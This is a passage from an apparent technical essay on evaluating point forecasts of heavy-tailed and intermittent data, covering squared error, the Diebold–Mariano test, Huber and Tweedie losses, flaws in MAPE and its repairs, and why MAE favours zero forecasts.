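The cancellation also makes squared error usable when α is between 1 and 2. The expected scores are infinite, but the expected difference between two forecasts is finite and favours the one closer to the mean. That difference is a better basis for comparison than the percentage improvement in RMSE, which shrinks towards zero as data accumulate because the RMSEs keep growing while the difference in mean squared error converges.

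Extreme outcomes affect absolute error even less, because the difference |y − f₁| − |y − f₂| can never exceed the distance between the forecasts. In the sample of 100, each outcome of 10 favours the forecast of 10 by 10 units, and the outcome of 1,000 favours the forecast of 20 by 10 units, as would an outcome of a million. All moments of the difference are finite for any α, but the comparison now favours forecasts of the median.

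| Tail exponent of the outcomes | Mean squared error of one forecast | Difference in squared error | Difference in absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Finite, usual standard error valid | Usual standard error valid | Usual standard error valid |
| Between 2 and 4 | Finite, usual standard error invalid | Usual standard error valid | Usual standard error valid |
| Between 1 and 2 | Infinite | Finite expected value, usual standard error invalid | Usual standard error valid |
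| Below 1 | Infinite | No finite expected value | Usual standard error valid |

The table assumes fixed forecasts, but the naive forecast repeats the last value, so it is as heavy-tailed as the series. The difference between its squared error and that of a constant forecast still contains the square of the naive forecast, so α must again be above 2 for the difference to have a finite expected value and above 4 for it to have a standard error.

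### The same limit applies to every metric for the mean

Squared error is one member of the family of metrics that are consistent for the mean, so another member might seem likely to cope better. Take any metric of the form φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f) and subtract the score of f₂ from that of f₁. The term φ(y) cancels, and

S(f₁, y) − S(f₂, y) = k + [φ′(f₂) − φ′(f₁)] · y

where k = φ(f₂) − φ(f₁) + φ′(f₁)f₁ − φ′(f₂)f₂ depends only on the forecasts. The difference is again a straight line in the outcome. As Holzmann and Klar (2021) show in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, its variance is (φ′(f₂) − φ′(f₁))² Var(Y), which is infinite whenever the variance of the outcome is.

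If f₂ is the higher forecast, the line slopes upwards and crosses zero at a break-even point between the two forecasts. The higher forecast scores better if the sample mean is above that point. So every metric in the family compares constant forecasts using only the sample mean, and the metrics differ only in where they put the break-even point. For forecasts of 10 and 20, the break-even point is 15 under squared error and 14.4 under y log(y/f) − y + f, the slower-growing metric from the previous section. Switching to the slower-growing metric makes the outcome of 1,000 slightly more influential, since it now outweighs 223 ordinary outcomes instead of 197.

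The choice of loss matters more when forecasts change over time. Suppose one method's forecast f₁ is 1 in quiet months and 100 in busy ones, while another's forecast f₂ is 1.2 and 120. Under squared error, each extra unit of demand changes the difference between their losses by 2(f₂ − f₁), so a unit counts 100 times as much in a busy month as in a quiet one. Under y log(y/f) − y + f, each unit changes the difference by log(f₂/f₁), which is the same in both.

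### What this means for the Diebold–Mariano test

Forecasters commonly use the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether a difference in scores could be due to chance. The test averages the score differences over time and divides that average by a standard error that allows for correlation between periods. If the result lies beyond ±1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) lists the assumptions: the differences must have stable statistical properties and only weak dependence over time, and their average must follow a central limit theorem, so that it is close to normal in large samples.

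The usual central limit theorem requires a finite variance, so a test comparing the average losses of two fixed forecasts of the mean requires a tail index α above 2, whichever consistent metric the evaluator picks. If the forecasts are constant, the test checks whether the mean outcome differs from the break-even point, the outcome at which both forecasts have the same loss.

In the sample with one outcome of 1,000, the test statistic is only 0.5, so the advantage of the forecast of 20 is far from significant. Without the large outcome, all 100 differences would be identical, so their standard error would be zero and the forecast of 10 would appear certain to be better. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a related result for interval forecasts, which give a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. If no outcome in the sample falls outside the intervals, the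 scores depend only on the intervals' widths, and the test favours the narrower intervals whether or not they are better.

Frederiksen and colleagues measured how often the test goes wrong under heavy tails. They simulated score differences with a true mean of zero, so a 5% test should find a significant difference 5% of the time. When extreme differences were equally likely in both directions, it did so in 3% to 8% of samples. The table shows the results when 90% of the extremes had the same sign:

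| Tail exponent of the score differences | Diebold–Mariano, 1,000 periods | Diebold–Mariano, 100,000 periods | Subsampling, 1,000 periods | Subsampling, 100,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 1.3 | 35% | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The one-sided case applies to demand, deaths and losses, which have one long tail. The difference in squared error between two forecasts is linear in the outcome, so it also has one long tail. Most samples contain fewer extremes than the long-run average, which shifts the average difference in one direction and makes the standard error too small. The Diebold–Mariano test barely improves with a hundred times as much data.

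Subsampling, the alternative in the table, replaces the ±1.96 limits with limits taken from the data. It divides the sum of the differences by the square root of the sum of their squares, first for the whole sample and then for every block of about 1.5√n consecutive periods. The difference is significant if the whole-sample ratio lies outside the middle 95% of the block ratios. The method needs no estimate of α and works reasonably well when the exponent is 1.5 or higher. However, the simulations had at least 1,000 periods, far more than the monthly history of a typical spare part.

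Tails this heavy occur in real comparisons. *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails*, Yamashita's 2021 slides on joint work with Kim and Meddahi, reports tail exponents mostly below 2 for score differences between variance forecasts. Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten methods of forecasting a low quantile of daily returns on the South Korean won. The standard test implied that one model beat all nine others, but with subsampling they could no longer reject simple rolling-window forecasts as inferior. They used a quantile score, whose difference is bounded for fixed forecasts, but these forecasts followed market volatility and could be heavy-tailed themselves.

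### Trimming outliers

The simplest remedy, removing the largest outcomes before calculating RMSE, changes the target from the mean of all outcomes to the mean of those that remain. In the running example, dropping the highest 1% of outcomes lowers the best forecast from 6.6 to 5.5, and dropping the highest 5% lowers it to 3.9. The trimmed RMSE looks stable, but a planner who budgets 3.9 units a month will eventually run out of money.

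Trimming an extreme value is justified when the value is wrong, such as 1,000 typed instead of 10, but a genuine order for 1,000 units should stay in the evaluation.

### Huber loss

Huber loss keeps every observation but limits how fast the penalty grows. For a forecast error e and a threshold a chosen by the evaluator, it equals

½e² if |e| ≤ a, and a|e| − ½a² if |e| > a

Huber loss counts errors up to a threshold *a* quadratically and larger ones linearly. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology adopted it for temperature forecasts, as Taggart (2021) describes in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*. Its staff wanted a metric that scored five errors of 1°C as better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. They also wanted it to score a 9°C error followed by a perfect forecast as better than an 8°C error followed by a 4°C error. Squared error meets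 only the first requirement and absolute error only the second, while Huber loss with *a* = 3 meets both.

The target functional of Huber loss is the Huber mean, which lies between the median and the mean. In the sample of 100 outcomes, a threshold of 50 gives a Huber mean of 10.5. In the running example, the Huber mean is 2.5 for a threshold of a = 5, 3.7 for a = 10 and 4.9 for a = 20, so the choice of threshold determines the target. Taggart considers it an advantage that the Huber mean does not depend on the tails. That makes sense for temperatures, where the public thinks a 9°C error is not much worse than an 8°C one, but it is a drawback when most of the cost is in the tail. Huber means also don't add up across months or parts, as means do.

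The difference in Huber loss between two fixed forecasts can't exceed a|f₁ − f₂|, so comparisons work for any tail exponent. Zeros don't complicate the calculation.

### Poisson and Tweedie deviance

Two other metrics grow more slowly than squared error and still target the mean. One is the Poisson deviance, 2(y log(y/f) − y + f). Its name comes from fitting Poisson models, but it is consistent for the mean whether or not the outcomes follow a Poisson distribution.

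The Tweedie deviances are a family with a power p that controls how much large values count. Setting p = 0 gives squared error, p = 1 the Poisson deviance and p = 2 the gamma deviance. With p between 1 and 2 they match a distribution that has exact zeros and continuous positive values, much like demand for a spare part. At p = 1.5 the deviance is

4(√y − √f)² / √f

which equals 4√f when the outcome is zero. The forecast must be positive in both metrics. If a method forecasts exactly zero and demand then occurs, its score is infinite. This rules out a method that always forecasts zero, but software often replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the score then depends heavily on that number. For an outcome of 10, the Poisson deviance is 164 if the software substitutes 0.001 and 487 if it substitutes 0.0000000001.

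Financial forecasters use half the gamma deviance, y/f − log(y/f) − 1, and call it QLIKE. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) defines it for positive forecasts and outcomes, because log(y/f) is undefined at y = 0. Dropping the terms that depend only on the outcome leaves y/f + log f, which is defined at y = 0. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) points out that removing such terms doesn't change how forecasts rank. However, the shortened score has no lower bound. If a test sample contains only zeros, moving a forecast closer to zero always improves its score.

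Expected Poisson deviance is easier to estimate than expected squared error because Poisson deviance grows more slowly as the outcome increases. Its expected value is finite when the tail index α is above 1, and its standard error is finite when α is above 2. For squared error, the thresholds are 2 and 4. Poisson deviance has no such advantage for comparing two fixed forecasts, because the difference between their scores is linear in the outcome under both metrics.

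When forecasts vary, a less noisy measurement of the outcome with the same conditional mean can help more than a new metric. Holzmann and Klar simulated 1,000 daily variance forecasts and compared the correct type of model with three simpler ones. When they used squared daily returns, a noisy measure of variance, the Diebold–Mariano statistics under squared error were at most 1.0. With a more precise measure based on five-minute returns, the statistics were between 3.5 and 4.0 under squared error and between 4.4 and 5.6 under QLIKE. Few spare-parts planners, however, have a less noisy measurement available.

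QLIKE treats forecasts above and below the mean differently, which is a drawback. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) notes that it can favour forecasts that are too high. The Poisson deviance can too. If the mean is 10, forecasts of 5 and 15 score equally on squared error, but the Poisson deviance favours 15. The true mean still scores best in the long run, so the asymmetry matters only when all the candidate forecasts are wrong, as they usually are in practice.

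| Metric | Target functional | Best forecast in the running example | Works for zero outcomes | α needed for a finite expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 6.6 | Yes | Above 2 |
| Squared error without the highest 1% of outcomes | Mean of the remaining outcomes | 5.5 | Yes | Any |
| Huber loss, a = 10 | Huber mean | 3.7 | Yes | Above 1 |
| Poisson deviance | Mean | 6.6 | Yes, if the forecast is positive | Above 1 |
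| Tweedie deviance, p between 1 and 2 | Mean | 6.6 | Yes, if the forecast is positive | Above 1 |
| Gamma deviance | Mean | Undefined | No | Above 1 |

For budgets and other totals, the Poisson deviance or a Tweedie deviance with p between 1 and 2 works well alongside squared error, especially if the forecasts range from very low to very high. If the metrics rank the forecasts differently, the squared-error ranking probably depends on a few busy periods. Huber loss suits users who care less about the extremes.

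### Should anyone forecast a single number?

Some researchers reject point forecasts of heavy-tailed quantities altogether. In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters set up a debate about predicting the COVID-19 pandemic in *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis*. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) made the most detailed case against point forecasts in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They argue that a variable with α at or below 1 is "simply not forecastable", because it has no mean for the sample average to approach. Their rule of thumb extends this to α up to 2.5, where the mean may exist but takes too much data to estimate. For a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.13, they calculate that an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 normal ones.

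Under squared error, which of two constant forecasts is better depends on whether the mean lies above or below their midpoint. If the data are insufficient to estimate the mean precisely, they can't reliably rank close forecasts of it. Widely separated forecasts are easier to rank because a rough estimate of the mean is enough.

Taleb and colleagues also object to judging such forecasts by a single outcome. In their lognormal example, half of all outcomes fall below 13% of the mean, so a forecaster who correctly reported the mean would usually look far too pessimistic.

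In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) reply to an earlier essay by Taleb alone. They call the attack on point predictions a "strawman", arguing that serious modellers would never summarize a skewed distribution with a single number and would use the full predictive distribution. Yet much of their own evidence of failure compares single numbers. For example, one model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, and 896 people died. In the lognormal distribution above, an outcome that far below the mean occurs more than a quarter of the time. The miss still counts against the model, because one month of deaths in one state should be much easier to predict than the final toll of a new pandemic, but a single miss is weak evidence about a forecast of the mean.

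The two sides also disagree about the tail exponent, which Taleb and Cirillo had estimated to be below 1 from 72 historical pandemics. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that the worst outbreaks are more likely to be recorded, and that thousands of unrecorded ones may have killed more than 1,000 people. Taleb and colleagues reply that their data probably include most pandemics above that size, and that estimates from random subsets of 30 events are stable. This doesn't settle the objection, because resampling the recorded events can't show how many went unrecorded. If many smaller events above the threshold are missing, the tail will look heavier than it is.

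The dispute extends to full predictive distributions. Taleb and colleagues argue that a distribution built from past observations misses the extremes that matter most, and they prefer to estimate the tail exponent α. Both sides still reject the mean as a sufficient summary of a pandemic's possible toll. If α is at or below 1, squared error and the deviances have no finite mean to target, but quantiles and the probability of exceeding a given toll still exist, so forecasts of them can be scored.

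## Using percentage errors when outcomes can be zero or small

MAPE cannot be used for the spare part in the running example because it divides by demand, which is zero in most months. This is its best-known problem, but it also becomes very large when an outcome is small, and it favours low forecasts even when every outcome is well above zero. Most of the usual fixes avoid dividing by zero but still make zero the best-scoring forecast for the spare part.

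### Dividing by zero

If the outcome is zero and the forecast is positive, the percentage error |y − f| / y is infinite, and so is the average over any test that includes that period. If the forecast is zero too, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, so a forecaster who correctly predicts a month without demand gets no score. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* found infinite and undefined values on ordinary data, including the monthly sales of a lubricant and the monthly stock returns of Walt Disney.

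de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, worked out what happens if the evaluator accepts infinite errors and counts 0/0 as 100%. A forecast of zero then always costs 100%. Every other forecast has an infinite expected cost if the outcome has any chance of being zero, even one in a million. Zero is therefore the best forecast for a shop that sells a thousand loaves a day and closes unexpectedly once in ten years.

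Software can hide the division by zero. The *Mean Absolute Percentage Error* function in TorchMetrics, a machine-learning library, returns a very large number instead of infinity. If a user ranks forecasting methods by that number, the ranking depends almost entirely on the forecasts for periods when the outcome was zero.

### Outcomes close to zero

A series needs no exact zeros to produce an absurd MAPE. In this test the first three forecasts are good and the fourth misses by less than five units:

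| Outcome | Forecast | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.9 | 4,900% |
| Average | | 6.2 | 1,230% |

The last period contributes 99.6% of the MAPE. If its outcome had been 0.2 instead of 0.1, the MAPE would have halved to 605%, even though a difference of 0.1 may be within measurement error.

*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) found the same pattern in hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul. The model's typical error was about 14 bicycles. That is 2% of 700 rentals in a busy hour but 700% of two rentals in a quiet one, so the quiet periods dominated the MAPE.

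More data may not help, because the expected percentage error can be infinite, as it was in Gneiting's simulation. To see why, suppose the density of the outcome is at least c, a positive number, everywhere between 0 and some value b. Take any positive forecast f, and let d be the smaller of b and f/2. When the outcome is below d, the forecast misses by at least f/2, so

E[|Y − f| / Y] ≥ ∫ (f/2) · (c/y) dy = (cf/2) ∫ dy/y

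with both integrals running from 0 to d. The integral of 1/y down to zero is infinite, and therefore so is the expected percentage error of every positive forecast. A forecast of zero still costs exactly 100%.

MAPE divides by the outcome Y, which can give the errors a heavy tail even when the data have none. If the density of Y near zero is about c, then 1/Y exceeds a large number x with probability of about c/x. This is a power law with tail exponent 1, so its mean is infinite. More generally, if the probability of an outcome below ε shrinks like ε^k, percentage errors have tail exponent k. The expected MAPE is finite only for k above 1, and its usual standard error is valid only for k above 2.

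Exponentially distributed waiting times and outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 100 both have k = 1, so their expected MAPE is infinite. The positive demands in the running example don't have this problem, because a lognormal density approaches zero faster than any power of y as y approaches zero. Counts don't have it either once zeros are excluded, because the smallest positive count is 1.

### A preference for low forecasts

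When the outcome is positive, a forecast of zero has a percentage error of 100%, which is the most an under-forecast can have, while the error of an over-forecast has no upper limit. For example, if the outcome is 10, a forecast of 50 has an error of 400%.

Suppose next month's demand is equally likely to be 10 or 100. These are the expected percentage errors of four forecasts:

| Forecast | If demand is 10 | If demand is 100 | Expected error |
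|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 90% | 45% |
| 55 | 450% | 45% | 248% |
| 100 | 900% | 0% | 450% |

If demand is equally likely to be 10 or 100, a forecast of zero has a lower expected MAPE than the mean of 55, and a forecast of 10 has the lowest of all. A forecast of 10 remains best until demand of 100 is more than ten times as likely as demand of 10. Gneiting's result about the target of MAPE describes this shift towards small outcomes. The textbook chapter *Error measures* warns that it gives forecasters an incentive to bias their forecasts downward. A company that pays its planners according to MAPE should therefore expect to run out of stock.

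### Five repairs

The common fixes all give finite scores on the running example. The table compares a constant forecast of zero with a constant forecast of the mean, with the error set to zero when both forecast and demand are zero.

| Repair | Score of 0 | Score of 6.6 | Best constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the zero months | 100% | 80% | 3.7 |
| Add 1 to the denominator | 35% | 420% | 0 |
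| Symmetric MAPE | 80% | 150% | 0 |
| Arctangent version (MAAPE) | 0.31 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Total error over total actuals (WAPE) | 100% | 131% | 0 |

Four of the five reward a planner for never forecasting any demand, and the fifth ignores most of the months.

### Dropping the zero periods

The simplest repair averages the percentage errors over the n₊ periods with a positive outcome:

(100/n₊) Σ |yₜ − fₜ| / yₜ, summed over periods with yₜ > 0

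*Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2013) reports that many commercial packages leave out months where the outcome is zero and still label the result MAPE. A user who doesn't check may think the score covers every month.

If periods with zero demand are dropped, the forecasts for those periods have no effect on the score. *Error measures* objects that if a company produces to forecast, it matters a great deal whether the forecast for a month without demand was 100 or 1,000. Dropping the zeros also changes the forecasting target from expected demand to expected demand when there is any. Suppose a customer orders one unit in 20% of periods and nothing in the rest. A forecast of 1 in every period scores a perfect 0%, although it overstates total demand fivefold, while the true mean of 0.2 scores 80%. MAPE normally favors low forecasts,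 but dropping the zeros from such a series makes it favor high ones.

Prestwich and colleagues tested this version of MAPE by simulation. They compared three methods: always forecasting zero, exponential smoothing (an average of past demand that gives recent periods more weight), and a variant of Croston's method, which smooths the sizes of demands and the intervals between them separately. They assumed that a good metric would rank the Croston variant first and the zero forecast last. MAPE without the zero periods produced that order in three of the five simulations they tabulated, but ranked exponential smoothing first in the other two.

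This is weaker evidence than it looks. In one of the two cases, the scores were nearly equal, at 79.8% and 80.1%. In the other, demand came in streaks, with a 70% chance of occurring after a period with demand and a 30% chance otherwise. Exponential smoothing reacts to streaks and had the lower mean squared error, 0.245 against 0.264, so it was probably the better method in that case. The example of the single-unit orders is a better reason to avoid this repair.

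Prestwich and colleagues propose comparing each forecast f with the mean m of the demand process instead of the actual outcome, which turns the percentage error into 100 × |m − f| / m. This fails only if there is no demand at all, and it gave their preferred order of forecasts in all five simulations. The evaluator can calculate m in a simulation but has to estimate it with real data, for example with a moving average, and the forecast closest to that estimate then gets the lowest error.

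### Adding a constant to the denominator

Another option is to divide the error by y + c, or by the larger of y and c, where c is a small positive constant. A forecast of f for a period with a zero outcome then has an error of f/c. The choice of c is arbitrary, and it can determine which method ranks best.

Suppose a test has one month with no demand and one with demand of 100. Method A forecasts 2 and 100, so it is slightly too high in the quiet month. Method B forecasts 0 and 50, so it misses half the demand in the busy month. Dividing by y + c gives:

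| c | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000% | 25.0% | B |
| 1 | 100% | 24.8% | B |
| 10 | 10% | 22.7% | A |

The winner changes from method B to method A as the constant c rises past 4.2. This version of the percentage error therefore depends on the unit of measurement, which percentage errors are supposed to avoid. With c = 1, method B wins if the company records demand in single units. If it records the same demand in dozens, c = 1 stands for 12 units and method A wins.

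When most outcomes are zero, the best constant forecast is zero whatever the value of c. Dividing by y + c weights each absolute error by 1/(y + c), which is largest when the outcome is zero. In the running example, the zero months have 60% of the probability and so at least 60% of the total weight. The best constant forecast is the weighted median, which is therefore zero.

### Symmetric MAPE

Some forecasters avoid zeros by dividing by the forecast instead of the outcome. This reverses the bias. An over-forecast can then cost at most 100%, however large it is, while an under-forecast has no limit. Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) is a compromise that divides by the average of the two:

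sMAPE = (100/n) Σ |yₜ − fₜ| / ((|yₜ| + |fₜ|)/2)

Each term lies between 0% and 200%. If the outcome is zero and the forecast f is positive, the term is |f| / (|f|/2), which is 200% regardless of the size of f.

In the running example, always forecasting zero gives an error of 200% in each of the 40% of months with demand. If forecasting zero when demand is zero counts as no error, the average is 0.4 × 200% = 80%. Any positive forecast has an error of 200% in each of the other 60% of months, which adds 0.6 × 200% = 120% to the average before counting any error in the months with demand. The best positive constant forecast is 10, the median of the positive demands, and its average error is 148%. With demand sizes like these, always forecasting zero beats every positive constant once about 39% of the months have no demand.

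Two details of the calculation can reverse the ranking. A forecast of 0.0001 scores almost 200%, so rounding it to zero lowers the score by 120 percentage points without changing any decision. If the evaluator leaves out months where both the forecast and the outcome are zero, instead of counting them as correct, the zero forecast scores 200%, the worst possible value and worse than any sensible positive forecast. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, therefore requires anyone who reports sMAPE to state how they treat these months.

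The word "symmetric" in sMAPE's name is also misleading. Swapping the outcome and the forecast leaves sMAPE unchanged, whereas MAPE is 25% for a forecast of 10 and an outcome of 8, and 20% for the reverse. But for a given outcome, sMAPE is larger when the forecast is too low than when it is too high by the same amount, as *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999) pointed out. If the outcome is 10, sMAPE is 10.5% for a forecast of 9 and 9.5% for a forecast of 11, and it is 200% for a forecast of 0 and 67% for a forecast of 20. On series without zeros, sMAPE may therefore favour forecasts that are slightly too high.

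A modified version keeps the denominator from getting too small. It divides 200|y − f| by |y| + |f| + 0.1 or by 0.6, whichever is larger. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticizes the fixed cut-off because it can't suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1. The modified version also does little for the spare part, since a forecast of 6.6 in a month without demand still gives an error of 197%.

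### The arctangent version

Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, designed a version of MAPE specifically for series with zeros. They treat the outcome and the absolute error as the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. MAPE uses the slope, |e|/y, which becomes infinite as y approaches zero. The mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE) uses the angle, which can't exceed a right angle:

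MAAPE = (1/n) Σ arctan(|yₜ − fₜ| / |yₜ|)

The result is in radians and ranges from 0 to π/2 (about 1.57). Small errors hardly change (20% becomes 0.197), but large ones shrink greatly (4,900% becomes 1.55). In the four-period test above, MAAPE is 0.44, which looks reasonable, but the period with an outcome of 0.1 still contributes 89% of it.

MAAPE has the same fault as sMAPE when the outcome is zero, because every positive forecast gets the maximum error of π/2. In the running example, forecasting a positive value every month gives a MAAPE of at least 0.6 × π/2 = 0.94. Always forecasting zero gives an error of π/4 in each month with demand and a MAAPE of 0.31, again provided that a zero forecast counts as no error when the outcome is zero.

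*Share, Collaborate, Benchmark* (2023) chose MAAPE for forecasts of passenger numbers at individual stations because it gives a value when a station records no transactions, but did not propose it as the standard metric for the field. When a station has no passengers, the error depends only on whether the forecast was exactly zero, so a forecast of one passenger scores the same as a forecast of a thousand.

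### Total error over total actuals

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up the errors and the outcomes before dividing:

WAPE = Σ |yₜ − fₜ| / Σ |yₜ|

WAPE is the MAE divided by the average outcome. One can also read it as an average of percentage errors weighted by each period's outcome, so percentage errors on small outcomes count for little. In the four-period test, WAPE is 24.9/300.1 = 8.3%, compared with a MAPE of 1,230%. Errors in periods with zero outcomes count in full, so a forecast of 1,000 in such a period adds ten times as much to WAPE as a forecast of 100. WAPE is undefined only if all the outcomes are zero.

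That makes WAPE the best of the five repairs, but it still favours forecasts of the median. All methods in a test share the same denominator, so WAPE ranks them exactly as the MAE does. A forecast of zero always scores 100%. In the running example, every positive constant scores worse, including the mean, which scores 131%. A reader who sees 131% is likely to conclude that the forecast is useless, although the mean is the right number for the budget.

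The denominator also makes WAPE hard to compare between test periods. Suppose the planner forecasts 6.6 in each of twelve months and the only order all year is for 5 units. The absolute errors sum to 74.2 and the WAPE is 1,484%. If the order had been for 100 units, the errors would have summed to 166, more than twice as much, but the WAPE would have been 166%. With a tail exponent α at or below 1, the total of the outcomes becomes far larger than the total of any constant forecast as the test period gets longer, so the forecast's WAPE approaches 100%.

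All-zero tests are common for slow-moving parts. A part with demand in one month out of ten, like the typical Royal Air Force part, has no demand in 28% of twelve-month tests if demand is independent from month to month.

An evaluator who needs a percentage for forecasts of the mean can divide the RMSE by the average outcome instead. In the running example, this gives 241% for forecasting the mean and 261% for forecasting zero. Both percentages are high, but the mean, which is the better forecast, correctly gets the lower one.

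### Where MAPE works

MAPE became popular for good reasons. Managers can understand "off by 8% on average" without knowing the units, and can compare forecasts for a product sold in tonnes with those for one sold in boxes. Most textbooks recommended MAPE when *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* appeared, and it was the main metric of the M-competition, an influential comparison of forecasting methods published in 1982. Relative error is also sometimes what matters. De Myttenaere and colleagues give the examples of finance, where people measure gains and losses in relative terms, and prices, where customers may react more to relative changes than absolute ones.

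Percentage errors are less easy to interpret than they seem. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that a MAPE of 1% may be good or bad, depending on how well a simple benchmark does on the same series. But the other objections to percentage errors matter little for suitable data.

MAPE is sound when the scale has a true zero, every outcome stays far above zero, and outcomes stay fairly close to their predicted level. Without a true zero, percentage errors depend on the unit. A miss of 2°C at 20°C is a 10% error, but in Fahrenheit the same miss is 3.6 degrees at 68, or 5.3%. The third condition keeps the downward bias small. For a lognormal outcome with a log standard deviation of 0.1, the best forecast under MAPE is only 1.5% below the mean, but at 0.3 it is 13% below.

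A city's daily electricity use meets all three conditions, and de Myttenaere and colleagues mention a public contest that used MAPE to score forecasts of electricity consumption. On such series, MAPE and WAPE are nearly equal. A large difference between them is a sign that small outcomes are dominating the MAPE.

### How recent papers treat zeros

Forecasting papers from 2025 and 2026 follow no common rule for handling zero or small outcomes. *Predictive Modelling of Solid Waste Generation through Time Series Analysis* (2026) uses the plain percentage error formula, which is reasonable as long as the amount of waste never gets close to zero. *HopFormer* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) leaves out outcomes that are exactly zero but keeps those that are nearly zero. *AirQualityBench* (2026), a benchmark for air pollution forecasts, leaves out every reading below 0.1. A reading of 0.09 therefore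 has no effect on the score, while a forecast of 1 for a reading of 0.11 has an error of 809%. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026) keeps all periods and divides by a small constant when demand falls below that constant.

Other papers have moved to WAPE, under various names. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) calls it WMAPE and uses it for epidemics, where observations can be at or near zero. It scores the median of each predictive distribution, which is the right point forecast for this metric. *Conformal Adversarial Generative Ensemble* (2026) calls it MAE% and prefers it to MAPE for demand forecasts. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) still includes sMAPE but warns that it becomes unstable when the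 outcome and the forecast both approach zero.

These choices make published percentages impossible to compare. Take the four-period test again, but with a last outcome of 0.05 instead of 0.1. The forecasts are still 90, 110, 100 and 5:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave out exact zeros only | 2,480% |
| Divide by at least 1 | 129% |
| sMAPE | 54% |
| WAPE | 8.3% |
| Leave out outcomes below 0.1 | 6.7% |

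The first, second and last of these could all appear in a paper as "MAPE".

The metric can also change which model looks best. Zhang and colleagues compared eleven models on electricity prices. The model with the lowest MAPE (33.3%) ranked eighth on MASE, while the model with the lowest MASE had a MAPE of 34.4%. Possible explanations are near-zero prices and MAPE's bias toward low forecasts.

Some recent work omits percentage errors from its main results. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Numerical Time Series*, rank 31 models by a scaled error and a quantile score. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, report MAPE only in the supplement to their simulation study; it is undefined on the study's intermittent series. However, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* criticized papers at leading machine-learning conferences for treating MAPE as a generic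 measure of error and using it on clearly unsuitable series.

Kazemzadeh and Naderi have the most transparent rule, which is to report an undefined percentage error as undefined instead of replacing it with a constant. Evaluators who drop periods can be nearly as transparent if they state the cut-off and the share of periods they dropped. In the running example, readers would then learn that the score covers only 40% of the months.

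## Using absolute error when most outcomes are zero

MAE never divides by an outcome, so it can be calculated for any series, and a single extreme month affects it much less than it affects RMSE. But when more than half of the outcomes are zero, always forecasting zero gives a lower MAE than any other constant forecast, however large the other outcomes are.

### Why zero has the lowest absolute error

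Compare a forecast of zero with a positive forecast f. In a period without demand, zero is exactly right and f misses by f. In a period with demand y, zero misses by y and f misses by at least y − f, so f reduces the error by at most f. If a share q of the periods have no demand, switching from zero to f therefore changes the MAE by at least

q · f − (1 − q) · f = (2q − 1) · f

The demand sizes cancel out, and the result is positive whenever q is above one half. In the running example q is 0.6, so forecasting 6.6 instead of zero raises the MAE by at least 0.2 × 6.6 ≈ 1.3. The actual increase is 2.1, because some orders are smaller than 6.6.

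A forecast that changes from month to month can have a lower expected MAE than a constant forecast of zero only if demand is more likely than not in some months. Suppose a planner knows that the maintenance season raises the chance of an order from 10% to 45%. This information is valuable, but using it can't lower the expected MAE because zero is still the best forecast in every month.

Products with very different average demand can have the same best forecast under MAE. Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, gives the example of three products with Poisson demand averaging 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period. The best forecast is zero for all three, although the third sells twelve times as much as the first, because the median of Poisson demand stays at zero until the mean reaches about 0.69.

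### MASE and WAPE give the same ranking

On a single series, MASE and WAPE only rescale the MAE, so they rank forecasts in the same order.

The scaling can make the zero forecast look good, though. If months in the running example are independent, the naive forecast's average error is about 10.7 over a long history. Always forecasting zero then has a MASE of 0.62, and forecasting the mean has one of 0.81. A reader who knows that a MASE below 1 means a smaller average error than the naive forecast's could mistake the zero forecast for a good model.

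Hyndman (2006), in *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, recommended MASE for this kind of series because older metrics could be infinite or undefined. MASE largely solves that problem, which Morlidge (2015), in *Measuring the Quality of Intermittent-Demand Forecasts*, calls the "denominator problem". Morlidge argues that practitioners had overlooked a bigger "numerator problem", the absolute error itself.

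### Warnings from forecasters

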